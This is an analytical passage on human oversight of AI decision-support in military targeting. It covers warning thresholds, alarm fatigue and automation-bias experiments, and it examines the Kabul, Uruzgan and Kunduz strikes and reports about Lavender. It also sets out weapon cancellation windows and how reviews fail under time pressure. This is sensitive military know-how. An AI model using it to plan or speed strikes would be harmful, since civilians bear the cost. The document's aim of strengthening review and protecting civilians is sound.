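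IHL does not specify how many false alarms a force should accept to prevent one unlawful strike. Officers may be reluctant to write down a number, but any warning threshold implies one. A force that chooses the medium setting here accepts one more unlawful strike to avoid 198 false alarms, even if nobody has calculated this.

A low threshold can also catch fewer violations than a higher one if there are too few reviewers. Suppose the reviewers have 36 hours in total. At the medium threshold, they can review all 107 warnings and find the eight unlawful strikes. At the low threshold, there are 306 warnings, and they can review only 108. If they review the warnings in random order, they will find about three unlawful strikes. Reviewing the warnings with the strongest evidence first would largely solve this problem.

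Designers can also reduce the time reviewers spend on false alarms. If a warning shows the list entry beside a current image of the building, a reviewer might need two minutes instead of 20. Reviewing the 297 false alarms would then take about ten hours, so the force could set a lower warning threshold.

### Too many warnings, and none at all

At the low threshold, an operator who dismissed every warning unread would be right 97 per cent of the time. People who receive many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is familiar to hospital staff who work among constantly beeping monitors.

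If five databases list the same clinic, the system should issue only one warning, and it should repeat a resolved warning only if the facts change. Urgent warnings should look and sound different from the others. If a warning about an old image sounds the same as one about a bus arriving at the clinic, operators will learn to treat both as routine.

When no warning appears, operators can wrongly assume that the software has cleared the target. Researchers use the term "omission error" for a failure to act because an automated system gave no alert. Minab may be an example, since some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

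The absence of a warning can be evidence that a strike is lawful. At the medium threshold, the chance that a strike is unlawful falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 450 if the system raises no warning. But this holds only for the kinds of violation the system checks for. If it never checks the age of images, for example, the absence of a warning is not evidence that they are up to date.

A blank space or a green tick does not show whether a check found nothing or did not run. The screen should list the checks that ran and those that did not, for example: "No listed site within 35 m, list of 3 March. Image age not checked, no date in file." Operators would then know what they still had to check themselves.

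### Advice, written answers and blocks

An advisory warning appears on the screen and leaves the operator free to continue. Commanders have good reason to prefer this, because it takes little time and keeps the decision with the people who have the legal duty to make it. It also suits uncertain evidence, such as a shape on a roof that may be an emblem. But an operator in a hurry can dismiss it with a click.

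Other warnings could require a written answer before the strike can go ahead. This makes it harder to ignore a doubt and leaves a record of what the commander knew, which would help a court apply the reasonable commander test. Soldiers may object that they can't type under fire and that the record could be used against them. They may also get into the habit of writing "reviewed, lawful" every time without considering the warning.

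Operators using Arkin's adviser tick boxes and type their names, which they can do without knowing anything about the target. A question that asks for evidence, such as "What shows that the shells are still in the warehouse?", is harder to answer carelessly. A good answer would be "crates visible through the door at 13:20", and a commander who has no answer has a reason to wait.

A hard block prevents the strike. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wise to leave out any override, so that operators have no opportunity to break the law and the system can err only by not firing. The legal case for this is fairly strong, because IHL forbids many attacks and rarely requires one. A commander who holds fire unnecessarily does not usually break any targeting rules.

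Blocking a strike can still lead to deaths, including those of civilians whom the target is about to attack. A wrong entry on the no-strike list could protect a rocket launcher, and an enemy who learned how the block worked could exploit it. Medical units can also lose their protection, so a permanent block would rule out some lawful attacks. And if a block stops a precise missile, troops may turn to artillery that has no such check and is more dangerous to everyone nearby.

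These arguments favour a response that depends on what the system has found. When a weapon's effects would reach a listed hospital, the fact is clear and a mistake would be grave, so the system should hold the strike until a second authorised person confirms a specific, dated reason to proceed. For old images and contradictory records, the system should require a written answer, because someone can usually investigate them before the attack. A possible emblem in a poor image may justify only advice and a request for a better picture.

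If a person walks into the blast area while the weapon is in flight, there is no time to write anything down. For such cases, Bornstein describes a "wave-off", in which the operator diverts or aborts the strike. The abort request that Hinck and colleagues propose would also need an answer within seconds, but the operator may be looking elsewhere or the radio link may have failed. The force therefore has to decide before launch whether the weapon should abort or continue if nobody replies.

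## Attention, time pressure and reliance on the machine

A warning that requires a response within seconds is useful only if someone is paying attention. Even an attentive operator may look straight at the decisive detail without noticing it, or notice it but defer to the software when the software's output contradicts it. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure for decades, mostly outside the armed forces, and a few recent experiments have used military participants.

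### Watching for something rare

Attention fades quickly when people watch for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated the work of radar operators by asking people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. An operator watching for civilians at a suspected rocket store has much the same job. After three hours of watching an empty courtyard, the operator may miss a child who crosses it in ten seconds.

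People also overlook things they aren't looking for. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules and put a picture of a gorilla in one of the scans. Twenty did not report it, though eye-tracking showed that most of those had looked directly at it. An operator searching for launchers could miss a playground in the same way.

Tired people can also become too sure of themselves. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) reports an experiment in which people looked for undersea threats with and without software that marked possible ones. The marks did not improve detection when participants were alert, but detection with the marks did not get worse as participants tired. However, tired participants grew more confident in their false alarms, which in targeting means seeing threats that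 are not there. If a commander asks a tired operator "are you sure?", a firm yes may therefore be less reliable than it would be from an alert one.

### Losing the thread

A person who builds a case knows its weak points. An analyst who spends a morning compiling the file on the warehouse beside the clinic will remember that two images were taken in fog and that an informant changed his story. A reviewer who receives the finished file from software may know only that the warehouse scored 92. If the lorry then leaves, the analyst will see at once that the shells may have gone, while the reviewer first has to work out why the lorry matters.

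In Wavell Room's *Algorithms of war*, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross argue that planners who use software's recommended plans without working through the steps themselves will probably have a limited understanding of the situation and the people in it. They add that automated aids can make users less alert.

Too much work can have the same effect as too little involvement. Suppose an operator supervises four video feeds, each showing a courtyard, and watches each for 30 seconds in turn. Each feed then goes unwatched for 90 seconds at a time. If someone takes 20 seconds to run across one courtyard and disappear indoors, the operator will have that feed in view for at least part of the run only about 42 per cent of the time ((30 + 20) ÷ 120). The other 58 per cent of the time, the operator will miss the whole run and return to a courtyard that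 looks the same as before.

### Endsley's automation conundrum

The "automation conundrum", named in 2017 by Mica Endsley, whose definition of situational awareness is the standard one, makes all of this worse. She argued that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when it fails. Reliable software gives people little reason to check it, and people who rarely check lose track of the situation and get out of practice. They are then poorly prepared to notice when the software makes a mistake.

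A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers are used to finding mistakes and catch 80 per cent of them, so ten wrong targets get through. A new version makes only ten mistakes, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch just 20 per cent, so eight get through. The software makes 80 per cent fewer mistakes, but the number of wrong strikes falls by only 20 per cent.

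These catch rates are invented. The conundrum means that a force cannot measure how well its reviewers perform with one version and assume they will catch the same share of errors after an upgrade. It is not a reason to buy bad software, because the new version in this example is still better.

### Redirecting a missile

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. While the Navy was developing it, the engineers Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to send to a new target (*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*). As many as 128 missiles might be launched in one strike, too many to search by hand for those with enough fuel and the right warhead. It was less clear whether the software should also recommend the best of the suitable missiles.

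Sixty-four students at the University of Virginia trained for an hour and a half and passed a quiz on the display, a printed grid of missiles and targets. Each student chose a missile twice, once from the grid alone and once with symbols that ranked the three candidate missiles. Half of the students also received intelligence that the ranking could not take into account and that made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

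The students decided much faster with the ranking (partial eta squared = 0.374, where 0.14 is commonly considered a large effect). Overall, the ranking made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.222). But students chose the right missile less often when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024; chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about once in 40 tries).

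Students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to absorb, so their problem may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain accept that the test does not establish cause and effect. They still thought the risk serious enough to change the design, and in their next prototype the software found the suitable missiles but did not recommend one.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder ran an experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with correct advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. They concluded that unless advice is perfectly reliable, a display should present information without recommending an action. For the warehouse, that would mean showing "lorry left Wednesday, contents unknown" without "strike at 14:00".

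### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied who is most likely to follow a machine's advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the researchers chose at random whether it was correct.

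Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those in between, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. People who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every round right.

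Changing an answer was not always a mistake, however, because some of the advice was right. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so many of them had good reason to want help. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both AI quiz questions correctly. The study gives a force some reason to check how operators behave after a short AI course, but it doesn't show that such a course would make them worse.

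### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could verify the answer from the picture.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate rates of 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians when they count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjust for other differences. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the source was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

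This is encouraging, and it fits the experiments in which Australian cadets mostly trusted what they saw themselves. The West Point cadets' greater skill at the task may explain part of the difference between them and the civilians, since they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of military training from that of three years of growing familiarity with AI.

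Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably too high, because their count of rounds seems to include those in which the advice agreed with the participant, who had no answer to change. They count 1,592 rounds, close to the total of about 1,560 rounds with AI advice expected from 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

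The test could not measure omission errors, such as the reliance on Maven's silence that officials described after Minab.

### A robot's advice about whom to kill

People defer to a machine much more when they cannot check its answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants they were flying an armed drone, and showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image carried a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian". One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire.

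The robot told participants that it could make mistakes. In fact its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The students' decisions were no different when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid changed people's minds slightly more often than a plain machine that displayed text (68 per cent against 65 per cent). A force would therefore gain little protection by making its software look less human.

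When the robot agreed with them, participants became about 16 points more confident on a scale of 100, although its agreement carried no information. This could matter as much as the reversals. If an operator mistakes a clinic for a rocket store and the software makes the same mistake, the operator will feel more certain and may stop checking.

Participants were less willing to change their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies, so they did not simply obey the machine. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. It tested memory for a briefly shown symbol, and participants had no other evidence to consult, whereas a targeting officer can usually ask for another image.

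### Experience and moral distrust

Experts can also follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of inexperienced ones from 80 to 20 per cent.

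Distrust of machines on moral questions may not help either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand right and wrong. One considered it "useful for intel" but did not trust its advice. An officer with that attitude would refuse to let software decide whether civilian deaths are acceptable but might trust it on factual questions, such as whether a building contains civilians, and the decisive error at Minab was factual.

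### What civilian samples and simulations leave out

Participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die. Some had course credit or a few dollars at stake, while a real officer may face an inquiry. The higher stakes could make officers more careful, or more inclined to follow the software so that they can say they did.

The experiments also made bad advice common. Holbrook's robot disagreed at random in half of all rounds, which could have made attentive participants suspicious. If real software is wrong once in 100 times, the automation conundrum suggests that people will be less prepared for the error. But real reviewers have colleagues, other sources and more than ten seconds. The error rates in these studies could therefore be too high or too low for a targeting cell, so they are not suitable as forecasts.

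Even the West Point study tested students early in their careers on a single skill for about 12 minutes. It is weak evidence of how a major would perform in the tenth hour of a night shift, after four months in which the software has usually been right. No participant in these experiments had to notice a protected site or judge proportionality.

### Confirmation bias and the Kabul strike

People can also mislead themselves without software through confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what they already believe. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, for example, interpreted what they heard to fit the label "F-14". According to the Navy's investigation, that identification came from the crew, which contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew distrusted Aegis and rejected its correct identification.

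On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. American forces followed a white Corolla for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The people watching mistook his ordinary stops and the water containers he loaded for signs of an attack. No published account suggests that AI selected him as a target.

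Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that November. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the mistake to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

Stewart and Hinds treat Kabul mainly as a case of too little time. They quote the head of US Central Command, who said his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". That was true of the house where Ahmadi parked, but his forces had eight hours of video of the car, and watching it seems to have made them more certain.

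Suppose the people watching a driver start out 30 per cent sure that he is a bomber, then see him do ten ordinary things that an aid worker would be just as likely to do. These acts are not evidence either way, so the watchers should still be 30 per cent sure. If they instead treat each act as just 1.3 times as likely for a bomber, they will end up about 86 per cent sure (odds of 0.43 × 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 5.9).

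Military Times reported that a hearing of a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026 opened with a happier example. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them and saw panic, which did not fit the obvious explanation that this was an attack, so he told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A drone's camera would probably not have shown the man's face.

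### A thousand targets in a day

Reviewing 1,000 targets, roughly the first day's total in Iran, for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours. That would require about 21 people working without pause for a full day, or 63 people each working an eight-hour shift. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each need half an hour per target, the total is 1,500 hours. One specialist in civilian harm reviewing all 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each.

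AI makes the limits on review time more pressing because it cuts both the number of staff who prepare targets and the time they need. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even working day and night, those 20 people could supply only 480 hours of review a day.

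A large number of strikes in one day does not prove that anyone rushed the review, because a force may examine fixed targets months before a war. Spread over 60 days, the same 500 hours of review is little more than a full-time job for one person. But the review is then old by the time of the strike, so someone has to check what has changed. Comparing old and new images at three minutes per target would add 50 hours on the eve of the attack, which a small team could manage if the plan includes it.

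### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants. The 2024 report in *+972 Magazine* relied on unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent were errors. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

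The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that checks lasted seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If so, the crucial decision was where to set that threshold, and checking each name more slowly might not have changed it.

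Some of this disagreement may arise because the accounts describe different steps in the review. An officer might spend 20 seconds confirming a name that an analyst had already studied for an hour, or those 20 seconds might be the only human review. The published accounts do not establish which was usual. Logs showing when each reviewer opened a file, what they looked at and when they approved it would be much better evidence, but Israel has not published any.

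### Whether AI frees time for judgement

Supporters of decision-support systems argue that the systems give people more time to think. Much of the work of targeting is clerical, such as finding old reports or converting coordinates. If software does this work in minutes, lawyers can spend more time on difficult cases. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the hearing in September that AI can verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, which is what the staff at Minab needed.

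Stewart and Hinds think this oversimplifies targeting. Time spent earlier in the process also helps people understand the situation and find alternatives, so speeding up the early steps removes some of the thinking. Faster software cannot shorten the week it takes to observe a week's pattern of life at a house, and older recordings may mislead if the situation has changed, as it had in Kabul after the Taliban takeover.

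Commanders may also use the time saved to strike more targets. Suppose 40 people work eight hours each, for a total of 320 hours a day, and each target takes four hours to prepare and 30 minutes to review. They can process about 71 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to 15 minutes, they can process about 427 with the same review time per target.

| | Before AI | AI, same number of targets | AI, same review | AI, shorter review |
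|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation per target | 4 hours | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Review per target | 30 minutes | About 4¼ hours | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Targets per day | 71 | 71 | 427 | 960 |

A military could use the same software to spend more than four hours considering each target or to consider 13 times as many targets. With more targets, even if each review still takes 30 minutes and 1 per cent of approved targets are still wrong, the number of wrong strikes rises from fewer than one a day to about four.

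The available evidence suggests that militaries use the time AI saves to carry out more strikes. Military Times notes that the Pentagon's 2023 strategy for AI listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims, and the pace of strikes in Iran is consistent with that. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the time or information to challenge a recommendation. A commander could still use the saved time for review, as in the second column of the table. That would require an order setting how long each review must take, because operators under pressure will otherwise spend the saved hours on the next target.

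### Judging before seeing the recommendation

One remedy is to hide the system's answer until the operator has given their own. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), which studied people comparing photographs of faces, found that performance fell steeply whenever the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide independently and treat the AI as a second opinion.

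Having operators answer before they see the machine's recommendation is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants also answered before they heard the robot, and still reversed most of the answers it disputed. But an independent first answer does record the disagreement, which a force can use. If the operator writes "clinic" and the software then shows "rocket store", the system could refuse a simple change of answer and ask which new fact justifies it, or send the file to another person who has seen neither answer. The operator needs access to the evidence without the recommendation, which takes more time than approving a list, so the method is practical for fixed buildings but difficult for a missile that arrives in a minute.

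### Active search and counter-evidence

Operators stay more involved if they have something to find. Designers could have them mark every entrance to a target building on the latest image, or find the most recent evidence of what the building is used for, instead of asking them to approve the target. At Minab, an analyst who had to mark the entrances might have noticed that the school's were separate from the base's. A force should choose tasks that operators cannot complete without looking at the relevant evidence, and vary them so that they do not turn into routine clicking.

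Reviewers can also have a duty to look for counter-evidence. Said recommended measures to counter confirmation bias in strikes like the one in Kabul. The usual method is a "red team", a person or group whose job is to argue that the target is civilian. In the case of the white Corolla, this person would have asked what an aid worker's day looks like, and might have realised that nearly everything on the video fitted it. The role works best if its holder has not helped to build the case and can request another sensor. An officer who must argue against 50 targets a night will soon repeat the same objections.

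General warnings have had mixed results. In earlier research, permanent disclaimers did little to improve people's decisions, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings can reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. One of its experiments compared telling people how often the system was wrong with telling them how often it was right. People often respond differently to "wrong in 10 of 100 cases" and "right in 90 of 100", even though both state the same fact.

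Training probably helps too, given the West Point results. But CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Well-trained reviewers still need a display that shows the evidence and enough time to read it.

### Limits on workload and deliberate delay

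The most direct way to keep reviews from being rushed is to limit the number of targets each reviewer handles. With 30 minutes for each review and an hour of breaks, one person can handle 14 targets in an eight-hour shift. Ten reviewers can then approve at most 140 a day, so a commander who wants 1,000 in a day needs 72 reviewers or has to start the reviews earlier. The limit should count difficult cases more heavily, since a tank in open desert needs less study than a warehouse beside a clinic. Rotating people who watch live video, perhaps every half-hour, would also help them stay alert.

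Commanders will object that an enemy does not observe such limits. If rockets are landing on a town, a rule that delays the strike on the fifteenth launcher until the next day could cause more civilian deaths than it prevents. An exception for attacks in progress would meet this objection, provided that someone senior has to invoke it and record why. Without that condition, the exception is likely to become the normal procedure in the first week of a war, when target lists are longest.

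Deliberate delay, which soldiers call tactical patience, gives people time to see more and consider other options. It does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow and nobody is about to use what is inside. In Kabul, delay seemed dangerous because the watchers believed a bomb was on its way to a crowded airport. Delay also helps little if everyone spends it watching the same video with the same assumption. Before the wait begins, the team should write down what they would expect to see if the target were civilian, such as children coming home from school at one o'clock, and point a sensor at where it would happen.

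## Passing on a concern and stopping the attack

A pause before a strike protects civilians only if someone who sees a problem can act on it. An analyst who notices children near a target has to tell someone with the authority to stop the attack. That person must understand the warning as the analyst meant it, and must receive it while the weapon can still be recalled. The 1977 Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but how long they have to do so varies greatly between weapons.

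### The last moment to cancel

The figures in this table are illustrative. Actual figures depend on the model, the release height and the radio link, and armed forces rarely publish them.

| Weapon | Last moment to cancel | Illustration | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided bomb without a radio link | Release | It falls for about 35 seconds from 6,000 metres, and nobody can redirect it | "Release in 90 s. No recall after release" |
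| Laser-guided bomb | A few seconds before impact | The operator can move the laser spot to empty ground while the bomb still has height to turn | "Can divert to north field for 12 s" |
| Cruise missile with a working link | When a new instruction can still change its path | A flight of 800 kilometres at 880 km/h takes about 55 minutes | "Impact 14:00. Last diversion 13:58. Link confirmed 13:41" |
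| Loitering munition, a drone that circles and then dives into its target | The order to dive, or partway down if the model allows it | A dive of 1,000 metres at 50 metres per second lasts 20 seconds | "Circling, 18 min left. After dive order, 12 s to abort" |
| Autonomous weapon out of contact | The last working contact | Only limits set in advance still apply | "Contact lost 02:06. Cannot cancel. Search ends 02:40" |

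A countdown to impact can mislead, because people need time to pass on a message and act on it. Suppose a cruise missile will hit at 14:00 and can accept a new course until 13:58. The controller needs two minutes to enter and send the instruction, and the commander needs three minutes to decide. The analyst's message reaches the commander through two other people, who take two minutes each. The analyst therefore has to speak up by 13:49.

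Each screen should count down to its user's deadline, which is 13:49 for the analyst, 13:53 for the commander and 13:56 for the controller. Being able to send a stop request straight to the controller would give the analyst seven more minutes. Planners also need to choose an empty place to divert the missile to, since it cannot wait in the air for long.

With some weapons, operators have less time to stop an attack than the controls suggest. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the final stage of flight. If the operator has no link by then, they can cancel the strike only before that stage begins. Bode also describes systems that give a supervisor a limited time to veto an attack. If the supervisor is looking at another screen when that time runs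 out, the attack goes ahead as if they had approved it. Where a delay would endanger nobody, the safer default is for the weapon to abort if no one responds.

Once an autonomous weapon is out of contact, the main protection for civilians is a short search. If civilian vehicles enter the search area at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 15 per cent during a ten-minute search and 39 per cent during a thirty-minute one (1 − e^(−t), with t in hours). Before approving the launch, the commander should see how long nobody will be able to cancel the attack.

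In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish prior control, exercised before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, exercised as it arises. Prior control gives people more time to think, while real-time control lets them use the latest information. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes. They also warn against giving a person a decision without enough time or information, because that person then becomes the scapegoat for a bad design. An abort button that appears three seconds before impact would put an operator in this position.

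### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, the people involved had plenty of time. American special forces and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, while a Predator drone followed vehicles that they suspected of carrying Taliban fighters. American helicopters eventually attacked three vehicles with more than 30 civilians inside. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

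The drone's crew worked from an air base in Nevada. Video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures and typed messages to the crew. The pilot then radioed an air controller in Khod, who reported to the ground force commander, the officer who would decide whether to attack. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, uses the investigation's interviews and transcripts to trace what happened to the analysts' messages.

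At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot asked why the analysts had not written "possible child". The pilot then told the air controller that there were two *possible* children. At 05:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, he reported a potential use of human shields without consulting the analysts.

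By 07:10 the vehicles had turned west. The analysts wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far from the troops to be outflanking them. The crew replied that it was too soon to tell, and nobody passed the analysts' assessment on to Khod. The pilot later said that he had made the safest calls for the troops on the ground, which to him meant allowing for an attack on them.

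After 07:30 the air controller asked whether the children were toddlers or teenagers. The crew answered "early teens" before checking with the analysts, who agreed and then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. He later told investigators that a "military-age male" could be as young as 13. The description had changed from two children to two possible children, then to two early teens, and finally to one adolescent whom the controller regarded as a potential fighter.

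Type Investigations (2013) reports that Robert Otto, an Air Force general who examined the strike, blamed the crew's faulty communications for allowing adolescents "to be transformed into military aged males". An investigator on the Army's inquiry counted 13 passages in which the crew modified the analysts' assessments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. The crew's commanding officer objected that the crew had voiced their doubts only on the intercom, and that the air controller had been leaning towards a strike from the start.

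The record partly supports him, because the pilot did tell the controller about the children. But the pilot used weaker words than the analysts had and left out their assessment that the vehicles were not attacking. That omission may have mattered most, because the case for the strike depended on a threat to the troops.

The analysts also made mistakes, reporting that there were no women in the vehicles when there were. If the crew had passed on every message word for word, the commander would have known more about the children and the vehicles' route, but he would still have believed that no women were present. CTV News reported that the helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing.

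Headquarters could have questioned the crew's account. The night duty officer at Kandahar, who had been in the job for three weeks, watched the video for hours but did not wake his superiors. His replacement fetched the military lawyer, who arrived shortly after 08:00, nearly two and a half hours after the first report of a child. Another change of wording made the situation seem more urgent. The ground commander had declared an "AirTIC", an informal request for aircraft in case of a fight, but the helicopter crews heard "TIC", which means troops are already in contact with the enemy.

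The official findings blamed the drone crew for ignoring or downplaying signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that it was no threat. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments. Stars and Stripes reports that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report the likelihood of civilian deaths, even though the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

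### What each person needs to see

| Role | What the display should show | What happened at Uruzgan |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | What colleagues passed on, and whether the commander received it | The analysts could not hear what the crew told Khod |
| Operator | The analysts' exact words, the time left and any open objection | The crew reworded messages before sending them by radio |
| Lawyer | The evidence, doubts and planned attack, from the first sign of a strike | The lawyer read printouts on his way to the operations centre |
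| Civilian-harm specialist | Nearby homes, usual journeys and daily habits, and less dangerous ways to attack | The crew took dawn prayers as a sign of the Taliban |
| Commander | Unresolved doubts, who raised them and the last moment to cancel | The ground commander received the crew's reports through the air controller |

These people could share notes attached to the video or map. An analyst would click on the vehicle and write "two children, 05:38", and the system would save the note with its author, time and original wording. The pilot could add "crew has not seen them" underneath but could not edit the analyst's note. The analyst would see when the commander had opened it. A commander in the field may have only a radio or a small screen, but a note this short needs very little data, and someone can read it aloud word for word.

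Notes work better if everyone uses the same terms for certainty. The crew's complaint about the analysts had some basis, since they had written "possible weapon" but simply "child". If the evidence was equally blurred, both needed the same qualifier. "Adolescent" was also a poor choice, because the people in Khod understood it differently from the investigators. An estimated age range, such as "8 to 13", leaves less room for misunderstanding. A person's age does not settle whether they are a lawful target, so the note should also describe what the person is doing.

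Shared notes could make analysts more cautious about what they write, because an inquiry may read it later. A force can reduce this fear by treating honest mistakes in notes as normal and deleting or altering a note as misconduct.

### Recording dissent and placing a hold

A concern can reach the right person in time and still fail to stop an attack. In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in Kunduz province. The tankers got stuck in a river, and villagers came to siphon off the fuel. A German commander ordered two American jets to bomb the tankers. According to Geographical Imaginations, the pilots saw the crowd and proposed a show of force to scatter it. The commander overruled them and declared that troops were in contact with the enemy, although his garrison was ten kilometres away and no other coalition forces were nearby. Estimates of the civilians killed in the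 strike range from 60 to more than 140.

If the commander at Kunduz had been required to answer the pilots' objection in writing, as suggested for some software warnings, it would have been harder to dismiss. The form could include fields for the objector to state which fact is in dispute and what would settle it. Software could also have checked the claim that troops were in contact with the enemy against the known positions of coalition forces and displayed "nearest friendly unit 10 km". The written record would protect a commander who had good reasons by preserving them.

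A stronger measure is a hold, which blocks a weapon's release until someone with authority answers the concern. Suppose an analyst, an operator, a lawyer, a civilian-harm specialist and a commander can each place one. If each has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing that a target is unlawful, the chance that at least one notices is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). The chance is much lower if they all rely on the same faulty file.

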